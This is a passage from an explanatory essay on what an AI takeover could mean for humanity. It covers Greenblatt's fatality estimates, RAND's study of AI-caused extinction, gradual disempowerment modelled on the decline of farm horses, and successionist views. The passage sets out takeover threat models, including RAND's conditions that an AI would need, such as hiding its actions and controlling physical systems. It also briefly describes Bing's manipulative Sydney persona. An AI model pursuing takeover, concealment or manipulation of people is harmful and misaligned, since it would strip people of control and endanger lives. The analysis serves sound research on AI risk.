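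Nobody has any evidence about what aliens or simulators would want, and some might want a system not to spare people. If sparing people takes a billionth of a system's resources, a tiny motive would be enough to make it spare them, but an equally tiny dislike of people would be enough to outweigh any benefit from sparing them.

Soares thinks at least one version of the acausal argument is nonsense, though he finds it plausible that an AI would store people's minds and sell them to aliens. He wrote that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting "a small future" on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo. One participant objected that telling people they will almost certainly die is misleading if the speaker mainly cares about losing the rest of the universe, because most listeners care more about whether they and their families will live. Soares denied misleading anyone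 and said that every plausible future he could see after a takeover involved something he would call death.

### When a small reason is too weak

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, develops Christiano's side of the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He also estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of a system's resources, and that keeping them only as computer copies might take a trillionth. A system with a very weak motive to keep people alive might therefore choose an option that uses few resources, such as moving them into a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans.

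Greenblatt describes three ways a system could care slightly about people and still let them die. First, it might be impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.8% of the total value, which is millions of times more than a billionth. (He notes that impatient systems are less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal with humans.) Second, it might make a mistake or never get around to saving people, since organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities. Third, it might be competing with other AI systems.

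Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A month's delay would make almost no long-run difference to AI systems as a whole, but it could be fatal to one of them in a war. If their industries double every two weeks, a system that waits 30 days to protect people will face a rival about 4.4 times its size. Competition among many systems makes it harder for any one to seize control, but it could make people less likely to survive if they lose control to all of them. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

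Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. His estimate doesn't depend only on whether AI is indifferent to people, because conflict, fear and active dislike can also get people killed. In *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, a later exchange, he wrote that incidental killing by a system that didn't care at all was not most of the reason for his estimate.

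### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people alive at the time will die in expectation, and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. The first figure is an average over futures in which everyone dies, futures in which hardly anyone does, and those in between, so half is not necessarily the most likely toll.

To get these figures, he first puts the chance that a system has at least a small reason to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that such a reason isn't enough at 20%. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that a system has a small reason to keep people alive and that it is enough. He then lowers the remaining risk slightly, because some systems might care much more about people or not want to expand quickly. This gives a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it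 kills everyone.

| Cause of death | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A system that actively wants people dead or transformed | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including earlier failed attempts | About 25% of people in expectation | 5% |

The last row assumes that industry hasn't already killed everyone. The chances of extinction combine to slightly under 25%, which he rounds up. He then estimates that about 35% of people die in the futures without extinction, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

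He also counts it as death to change someone without consent into an extremely different person, but not to move a willing person's mind onto a computer. He uses "extinction" to mean that the takeover leaves every human dead in this sense within 300 years.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and his result depends mostly on his 85% estimate of the chance that a system would care even slightly. A reader who accepted much of his reasoning put that chance at no more than 10–15%, and neither estimate comes from a measurement. The reader gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to aliens. If 12% replaces 85% in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that small motives exist and are enough falls from about 70% to about 10%, and mass death becomes close to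 certain.

By Greenblatt's figure, someone who gives a 20% chance of takeover should give only a 5% chance of extinction from takeover. Greenblatt doesn't think the difference should change what people do about the risk, since survivors would still have lost control of their future.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

An AI's motives matter only if it can act on them. RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute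 it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports on a less reassuring Lancet study, which treats both dangers as unlikely but possible causes of extinction this century.

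RAND found disease a plausible threat. A few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population, so even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would not by itself cause extinction. But Vermeer's team thought a deliberate attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, but the team could not rule out an AI making the planet uninhabitable with much more powerful greenhouse gases, if it could produce them on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

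The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to get help from people and hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going once there were no people to maintain its machines.

Vermeer thinks that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

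The study is most reassuring about systems similar to those that existed when RAND wrote it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the verdict for AI acting on its own as "currently unlikely". According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND found that safeguards in the command systems "at present" kept AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but warned that this could change if countries brought AI into those decisions. RAND also assumed that humans would carry out any biological attack. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing a loss of human control.

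### A superintelligence with decades to act

Vermeer's list describes an AI that is trying to kill everyone in a world that people still run. After a takeover, some of his conditions would already hold, because the system would control the factories and power stations, and others would no longer matter, because it would have little need to hide. It could also cause extinction without intending to, if its industry made Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer's conclusion that extinction couldn't happen by accident applies to the attacks in the RAND scenarios, which don't include a machine economy that outgrows the planet.

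A takeover might also require far fewer deaths than extinction. In May 1940 German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army, defending a country of nine million, surrendered within a day. An AI system could win by making resistance look hopeless and decide later what to do with the people who had surrendered.

Living in remote places would protect people less over time. Suppose 800,000 survivors lived in 8,000 isolated groups, and each group had a 10% chance of dying out every year because of what the system was doing. About 340 groups would be left after thirty years, and probably none after a century. A disease that ended within a year would have left most of them alive. The calculation assumes that the groups don't grow or divide and that the danger never eases. Such a persistent danger would be odd if the system had no particular interest in killing them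 and had moved its industry elsewhere.

Several of the limits RAND found depend on the present state of the world. One is the number of warheads, which a system with its own factories and decades to use them could change. The laws of physics would still bind a superintelligence, but RAND found no physical law that guarantees human survival, and it found possible routes to extinction in two of its three scenarios.

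Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus is like building with Lego without instructions, and that if such work were easy, designing drugs would be too. This practical difficulty is a strong objection to forecasts in which an AI thinks of a plan and kills everyone within days, because cleverness doesn't guarantee that an experiment will work the first time. The objection is much weaker against a system that is already in control and can repeat the experiment for thirty years.

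Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, and he opposes halting AI development. His measures would make it harder for an AI system to kill everyone while people still run the world, but after a takeover the AI would run the surveillance.

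## From 2023: displacement without extinction

American farmers bought tractors because tractors did more work for less money, not because they wanted to get rid of horses. Within about forty years, horses went from pulling most of the country's ploughs to having very little work. AI could displace people in the same way, through ordinary commercial decisions and without any system seizing power.

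### From 26 million to 3 million

For most of the nineteenth century, new technology increased the demand for horses. Railways replaced the stagecoach, but a growing economy had more goods to haul, and trains couldn't deliver them to the door. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. The internal combustion engine reversed the trend. *Horses*, a 1944 item in a Utah newspaper, puts the peak on farms at about 21.4 million horses in 1915 and 5.9 million mules in 1925. Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959) gives a combined figure of almost 26 million in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940 and 3.3 million in 1958. Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA* gives just over 3 million for 1960, about 88% below the 1920 figure.

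Few people at the time expected this. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet that promised there would always be light jobs for some horses. A farming magazine from the same year said tractors would spare horses the heaviest work and leave them in better spirits. Even in 1940, most farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5% had a tractor and no horses. *Reshaping the Landscape*, by Olmstead and Rhode, treats the switch to tractors as a problem of replacing equipment, and finds that on this view farmers switched much faster than most accounts suggest. A farmer with a healthy team had little reason to replace it, so horses kept working for years after it stopped making sense to buy new ones.

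By Csorba's figures, the number of animals slaughtered between 1948 and 1958 for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, equaled about 40% of the fall in the population. Much of the rest of the fall presumably came from owners not replacing animals that died. On about two-thirds of the farms that still used the animals in 1956, they worked fewer than ten days a year.

Americans now own 10 million horses by Cowboy Way's rough estimate, presumably in large part because they enjoy them. So horses survived the loss of their work, but their survival has depended on their owners wanting to keep them. Samuel Butler expected people to occupy a similar position among machines.

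In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had on farms. A year earlier, in a passage quoted in *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he had written that he no longer trusted past experience as a guide because older machines replaced muscle, while computers were taking over the work of the nervous system, starting with simple mental tasks and moving on to harder ones. American employment has grown by more than half since then. But the horse population also grew for decades before it collapsed, so a long record of growth is weak evidence about what happens once a machine can do the whole job.

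Rising productivity is not reassuring either. It is usually measured by dividing output by the number of workers or hours worked. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used the switch from horses to tractors to show how peculiar this measure is. If the harvest had stayed the same from 1920 to 1958, the harvest per horse would have risen almost eightfold as tractors replaced horses.

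The comparison with horses fails in several ways that favour people. Horses owned nothing, so all the gains from tractors went to others. People own land, companies and machines, and anyone who owned enough AI would gain from it as farmers gained from tractors. People can also vote, strike, and tax the gains from AI to support those who lose work. They have no owners who could decide to stop breeding them, as horses did. None of this protects wages, but it gives people other means of support if wages collapse, and the power to change the rules.

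### An hour of work for fifty cents

Some economists expect comparative advantage, the principle behind Yudkowsky's example of hot dogs and buns, to protect human workers. Even if AI is better at everything, people earn more by trading than by not trading, but the principle sets no lower limit on what they earn.

Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $0.50, and companies can rent as much of it as they want at that price. No company will pay a human more than $0.50 an hour for the same work, so a bookkeeper will earn at most $4 for an eight-hour day. If food, shelter and other necessities cost $24 a day, the bookkeeper would need to work 48 hours a day to pay for them.

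Comparative advantage helps her. AI may have a smaller advantage in gardening because it needs an expensive robot, so replacing an hour of a gardener's work costs $1.50. If the bookkeeper takes up gardening and charges slightly less than that, she earns almost $12 a day, nearly three times as much as before. Her customers save money too, but she still earns less than half of what she needs.

Wages could hold up if at least one of these conditions were met:

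- **AI stays scarce.** If there are too few chips, companies will use them where they earn most. A chip that can earn $20 an hour designing drugs won't do bookkeeping for $0.50, so a human bookkeeper could charge up to $20.
- **Enough work still needs people.** There may be tasks that AI can't do, or that customers want a person to do. As other things get cheaper, customers have more to spend on these.
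- **Necessities get cheaper faster than wages fall.** If they cost $0.40 for each hour of work, a wage of $0.50 is enough.
- **The law makes AI more expensive.** A tax of $2.50 an hour would raise the price of the AI bookkeeper to $3, and a human could then charge the same.

Scarcity lasts only while demand for chips exceeds what factories can make. A tax is hard to maintain if other countries don't have one, because their companies can undercut those that pay it.

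Work that needs people could keep wages high for a long time, but wages could then fall quite suddenly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. At first, people move into the remaining tasks, which are worth more because everything around them has become more efficient. Eventually too few tasks remain to employ everyone. Rising wages therefore do not rule out a later collapse, since the number of horses also rose before it collapsed.

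It is less clear why wages would fall faster than the cost of living. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* acknowledges that the comparison with horses is weaker here, because AI could lower the prices of far more goods than tractors did. Wages might still fall faster because AI makes mental work cheap, while food and housing need land and energy, which machines also use. If machines outbid people for these, necessities could cost more than $3 even as most other goods became almost free. But the machine economy would have to grow enormously first, since data centres now take up a negligible share of the world's land.

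People can also live on income other than wages. Giving eight billion people $24 a day would cost about $70 trillion a year, roughly 60% of what the world now produces. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, the same payments would cost about 6% of output. But people would receive them only if they still had a claim on that output, through property or through a government that answered to them.

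### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these claims are less secure than they look. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and striking. Second, these institutions can't function without people, which limits how badly they can treat people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far, but they think it may matter more. They argue that AI could remove it gradually, without a sudden jump in ability or any system trying to gain power.

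People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. About 60% of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so companies mostly pay people to make things that people want. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies make. Each company still has good reasons to switch, because AI can work day and night, can be copied, and requires no social security contributions. A company that insists on human approval for important decisions will lose business to faster rivals. Students may also stop training for jobs that AI could soon do, leaving employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

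People might at first lose only their relative influence. Suppose they start with all of the world's income, and their income grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 30%. After twenty years they are about 80% richer but receive only about 1% of the total. They live better than ever, but have little influence over what gets built. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

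Ideas have also depended on people to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out, because societies that held it lost to others. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it only harmed people, and new versions might appear faster than people could learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is thin evidence for the larger claim, since people made Sydney famous. As an example of the milder outcome, Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are livelier than ever but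 have little influence on the countries around them.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives the population some power even over a dictator. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he fled the capital the same day. An automated army might obey orders that soldiers can refuse, such as firing on a crowd. Governments funded by oil can ignore their citizens more easily than those that depend on taxing them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes from AI. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws that few people could understand.

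Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem. If the government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, citizens would come to depend on the government for money just as the government stopped depending on their taxes. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and favorable laws would increase those profits. If the government regulated culture to protect people from AI propaganda, it would gain more control over what they believed. Giving voters more direct power would make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on their opinions.

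This part of the argument matters most because it concerns property and votes, which were the main reasons to expect people to do better than horses. It also explains why alignment might not be enough. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, competition among the owners could lead to a world that none of them wanted.

### Whether people would let it happen

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. AI companies need investors, customers, chip factories and reliable electricity. Mass unemployment could take away their customers, and riots or a new government could shut down their data centres. The objection is strong against versions in which people quickly become poor, but weaker if people are getting 80% richer, because they may see no reason to riot.

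Owners of AI might also keep control. Someone with a good lawyer can direct a court case without following every legal argument, and someone with a capable, aligned AI adviser might direct a company in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during very fast growth. England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners can fall behind, then, but the aristocrats lost to other people, so their example is weak evidence about whether humans as a whole would lose to machines. If a small group of owners did keep control, most people might lose their power, but humans would still decide what happened to the world.

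Oil states don't always neglect their citizens. Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it already was one when the oil arrived. Rich countries also give pensioners the vote and fund care for people who will never be able to work. So institutions can go on serving people they don't need. But Norway needs its citizens for nearly everything except the oil, and pensioners often have children who work. There has not yet been a country that needed hardly any of its people, so we don't know whether its institutions would keep serving them.

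The argument depends on AI replacing people in most roles, which may not happen soon. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, defends treating AI as a normal technology unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to track displacement, including labour's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI. By their figures, labour's share in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century, so this measure showed no clear sign of displacement when they wrote.

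They say that current incentives lead to disempowerment and that people can still prevent it, though nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so. They also think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. They quote Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that killed everyone, with the last survivors most likely dying in the 2040s. Extinction does not follow from lost influence alone, however, because Christiano's point that keeping people alive would take very few resources applies here too.

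### Moravec, Pearce and Sutton on successors

Some people would welcome displacement by beings they regard as humanity's heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended this view in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years and then to leave biological humans behind. He thought of them as our children because they would inherit our culture, though not our genes.

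Moravec also described how a person might join them. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can switch between the layer and the simulation until she is satisfied that they feel the same. The surgeon then removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec thought the patient would survive, because a person is a pattern and the same pattern can run on different material. If he is wrong, the operation kills her and leaves a machine that believes it is her. Asking the machine wouldn't show whether she had survived, since it would claim to be her either way.

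David Pearce, whose history of anaesthesia supports his campaign against suffering, prefers a biological route to superintelligence. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012), he expects parents to select and then edit their children's genes, and adults to edit their own. People would also expand their brains, add implants, and use AI software to work out which changes to make. Each improvement would make them better at designing the next. He predicts "metamorphosis, not simple replacement", and compares humanity to a small child who stops being a child by growing up. He also thinks that digital computers have no experiences, so a world containing only such machines would have nobody to enjoy it.

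The comparison with a child fits only someone who changes during her own lifetime, not someone replaced by a different being. Pearce's route may also be too slow. He thinks changes to inherited genes would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to produce superintelligence. He expects adults editing their own genes to progress much faster, but says proper trials of radical changes would take decades. Such trials would be needed because mice given extra copies of a gene involved in learning became cleverer but also more sensitive to pain. Several AI companies hope to build superintelligence in the coming decade. Unless they fail, or AI speeds up biology enormously, the machines will be built first, and people will become posthuman only if they still control those machines or the machines let them.

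Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, accepts machine successors more readily. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to give advanced AI systems autonomy one day. Sutton, in *The future of AI*, suggests viewing AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". He gave his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*:

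1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people augmented with AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, but this doesn't follow with certainty. The lack of a world government makes a lasting halt to AI research difficult but not impossible, because countries can keep an agreement without one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere under a 1963 treaty, though France and China carried on. It is also doubtful that the most intelligent always gain power. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and a superintelligence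 would take control only if its aims gave it a reason to, or if people gave it control.

Patel accepted all four steps but was less willing to welcome the result. He said that the industrial revolution and the Bolshevik revolution were both great changes, and he would want to know which kind this was. Calling AI systems our offspring doesn't answer that question, because the Nazis were human too. He suggested that people treat AI as parents treat children, trying to give it good values without planning its whole life. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over governments or atom bombs, and that humans shouldn't feel entitled to the future because they were here first. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people without influence have still had some protection because others needed them, and they could lose that protection too.

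### Ending with or without successors

In Salon (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres argued that people who say they want to prevent human extinction often mean different things by it, and distinguished three kinds. Terminal extinction is the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Final extinction happens if the species also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if it leaves successors that lack something essential, such as consciousness. Torres objects that transhumanists and their allies care only about avoiding final and normative extinction, and would count some futures without *Homo sapiens* as progress.

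Torres (2025), in *Call for Abstracts*, uses the term "pro-extinctionism" for the view that AI or posthumans ought to replace our species, and says that this view is on the rise in Silicon Valley. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recounts that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when a *New York Times* columnist asked him in an interview whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel's hesitation is weak evidence of a movement, but Moravec and Sutton do describe the replacement of humans by machines as something to be proud of.

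The label can also hide a large difference, because whether humanity leaves successors is a separate question from whether living people agreed to the change. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* describes transhumanists as hoping that humanity will disappear "by climbing instead of falling". It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because we are *Homo sapiens*. Someone could hold that view and still be horrified by machines that killed everybody.

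| Course of events | Torres's terms | Do living people agree to it? |
|---|---|---|
| A disease kills everyone and nothing intelligent follows | Terminal and final | No |
| Conscious machines kill everyone and build a flourishing civilisation | Terminal only | No |
| Machines without consciousness kill everyone and carry on | Terminal and normative | No |
| Willing people and their descendants gradually become a new species | Terminal only | Yes, though later generations don't choose their starting point |

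Torres's terms group mass murder by conscious machines with gradual change that people undergo willingly. People who think only the survival of intelligence matters might accept both outcomes, but most people would probably consider the killing of eight billion people a catastrophe, whatever came afterwards.

### Chosen or imposed

The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 favours wide personal choice, and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argues that people have a right to modify their own bodies. By the same reasoning, they should have a right to refuse modification. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. But if succession is inevitable, as he also believes, individuals could refuse to take part in it, but humanity as a whole would have no choice about whether it happens.

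Leon Kass, a molecular biologist turned bioethicist, objects even to changes that people choose. He thinks limits and effort help give human life its dignity, and that widespread disgust at something like cloning can express wisdom that people can't put into words. The American Scholar answers that many people once felt the same disgust at homosexuality and interracial marriage. Disgust is therefore a poor reason to stop an adult from changing herself. Choices made for children are harder to justify. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Pearce replies that ordinary reproduction is also a genetic experiment to which the child doesn't consent.

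People who want to remain human may not need an argument that would persuade everyone else. *Alignment and Succession*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people may defend themselves and their way of life without proving that it is objectively best. One commenter imagined someone who gets to know an AI and chooses it as his descendant instead of having biological children. That choice harms no one, but if everybody made it, humanity would end within about a century without any early deaths. Pearce doubts that people will ever die out by choosing to be childless, because those who want children will keep having them and pass on whatever made them want to. So voluntary succession would probably leave some unaltered humans living alongside their successors.

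Suppose someone offers a brain implant to the gardener who earns less than half of what she needs. The implant would raise her pay to $10 an hour. Nobody forces her to accept, but she can't afford to refuse. If everyone were in her position, unaltered humans could disappear even though each of them had formally consented. The choice would be free only if people who refused could live on property or a public income, and Kulveit and colleagues expect both to become less secure as AI replaces human work.

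## From 2025: whether AI will spread like electricity

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the strongest recent case for using earlier technologies as a guide to AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over several decades, with people staying in control. Their argument builds on the fact that most powerful inventions have taken decades to change how people live. Farmers, for example, kept using horses for decades after they could buy tractors.

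They call AI "normal" but still expect its effects to be large. Narayanan told Mounk in an interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that AI would change mental work as earlier machines changed physical work, but over "decades, not months or years".

### Forty years to rebuild the factory

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power for machinery in American factories in 1900. They took roughly another twenty years to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

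Better motors alone would not have ended the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors often replaced only the engine and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This meant redesigning buildings, giving workers more freedom, and changing how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

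A company that gives its clerks a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who installed an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. Both technologies bring their full benefits only after work is reorganised, which slowed electrification and makes it a better analogy for AI than most. Unlike an electric motor, though, a capable AI system might help with the reorganisation. How much this shortens the delay depends on whether the hard part is working out a better arrangement or getting people to agree to it.

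### What slows each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages in how a new method comes to affect society. The examples in the table follow a slide presentation by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
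| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Making products reliable, especially where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | People making simple apps with AI | Learning what it does well and changing habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, norms and laws adapt | Highly personalised software | Reorganising work, changing rules, agreeing on what to do |

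The second stage can be slow even when the first is fast. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than twenty years because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis had a different problem. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its successes in testing were cases that doctors had already spotted. In use, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

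AI 2027, a scenario published in the same month, describes AI taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, gave the best-known reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and argues that self-driving cars took decades because existing AI needs far more data than a person does, which may not be true of future AI. This is a good reply about driving, but a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever the researcher is, and a hospital may take just as long to approve a new tool even if the tool learned quickly.

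Narayanan and Kapoor see limits on how fast AI can improve, but their forecast of gradual effects doesn't depend on those limits. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people should not adopt their view because a new model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough. They argue that the limits that keep AI's effects gradual lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt that it would have the expected effects.

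### Who adopts first

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. While hospitals were struggling with sepsis tools, doctors began using ChatGPT on their own. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

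Figures like these include anyone who uses AI at all. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check one treatment plan a week counts as a user, even if her hospital runs as it did before.

The reply's more important point is that AI companies can adopt their own models quickly. They understand the models, face little regulation in using them, and can start as soon as a model works. If AI speeds up AI research, a few companies can use each model to help build a better one while most banks and hospitals are still deciding what to buy. Slow adoption elsewhere would slow this process only indirectly, for example by limiting the revenue that pays for chips.

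### Adoption by 2026

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its launch. Electric lighting had reached only about 3% of American homes eighteen years after Edison's first station. But electricity companies had to run wires to every house, while ChatGPT's users already had phones and internet connections. ChatGPT spread quickly partly because of decades of earlier investment, though that investment will also help the next AI product spread.

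Businesses have been slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports Census Bureau figures in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Both figures come from a question the Bureau introduced in late 2025, which asks about AI used in any part of the business. The earlier question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. When the question changed, the reported share jumped from about 10% to almost 18%, mostly because of the new wording.

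If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will be using AI by early 2031, a little over eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took nearly forty years to provide half of factory power. However, a firm counts as using AI even if it does so for one small task, whereas David measured the share of power that came from electricity. The share of working hours in which people use AI is a closer comparison. It had reached at most 3.5% within two years, while electric motors took eighteen years to provide something under 5% of factory power. AI doesn't look slow by this measure either, but the measure counts all the time people spend using a chatbot, not just the work that AI does.

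The effect on output looks more like electrification. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Programmers still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to want it, and a bottleneck in that work would produce about these figures. If writing code were 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%.

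Economic statistics have not shown a break with the past. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI as Normal Technology* that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of jobs because growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%. Thompson adds that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose work once seemed easy to automate.

Some AI capabilities have advanced much faster than everyday use. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column from autumn 2026, contrasts OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts, which purportedly settle 377 open questions, with a bank chatbot that still cannot sort out a funds transfer. The contrast fits the four stages well. The later stages hardly matter in mathematics, because a proof needs no customers, road tests or changes in the law, and a computer can sometimes check it.

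*At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August 2026 essay which argues from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering needed to investigate questions from unpublished papers, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that judging which conclusions are worth drawing may still be a bottleneck even when the experiments are easy to run.

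So AI's number of users looks unlike that of earlier technologies, but its effect on output still looks fairly similar to theirs. That similarity is evidence against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment in the mid-2020s, but weaker evidence against AI 2027, which also predicts fairly gradual effects until AI can do almost everything people can.

### What more time would give people

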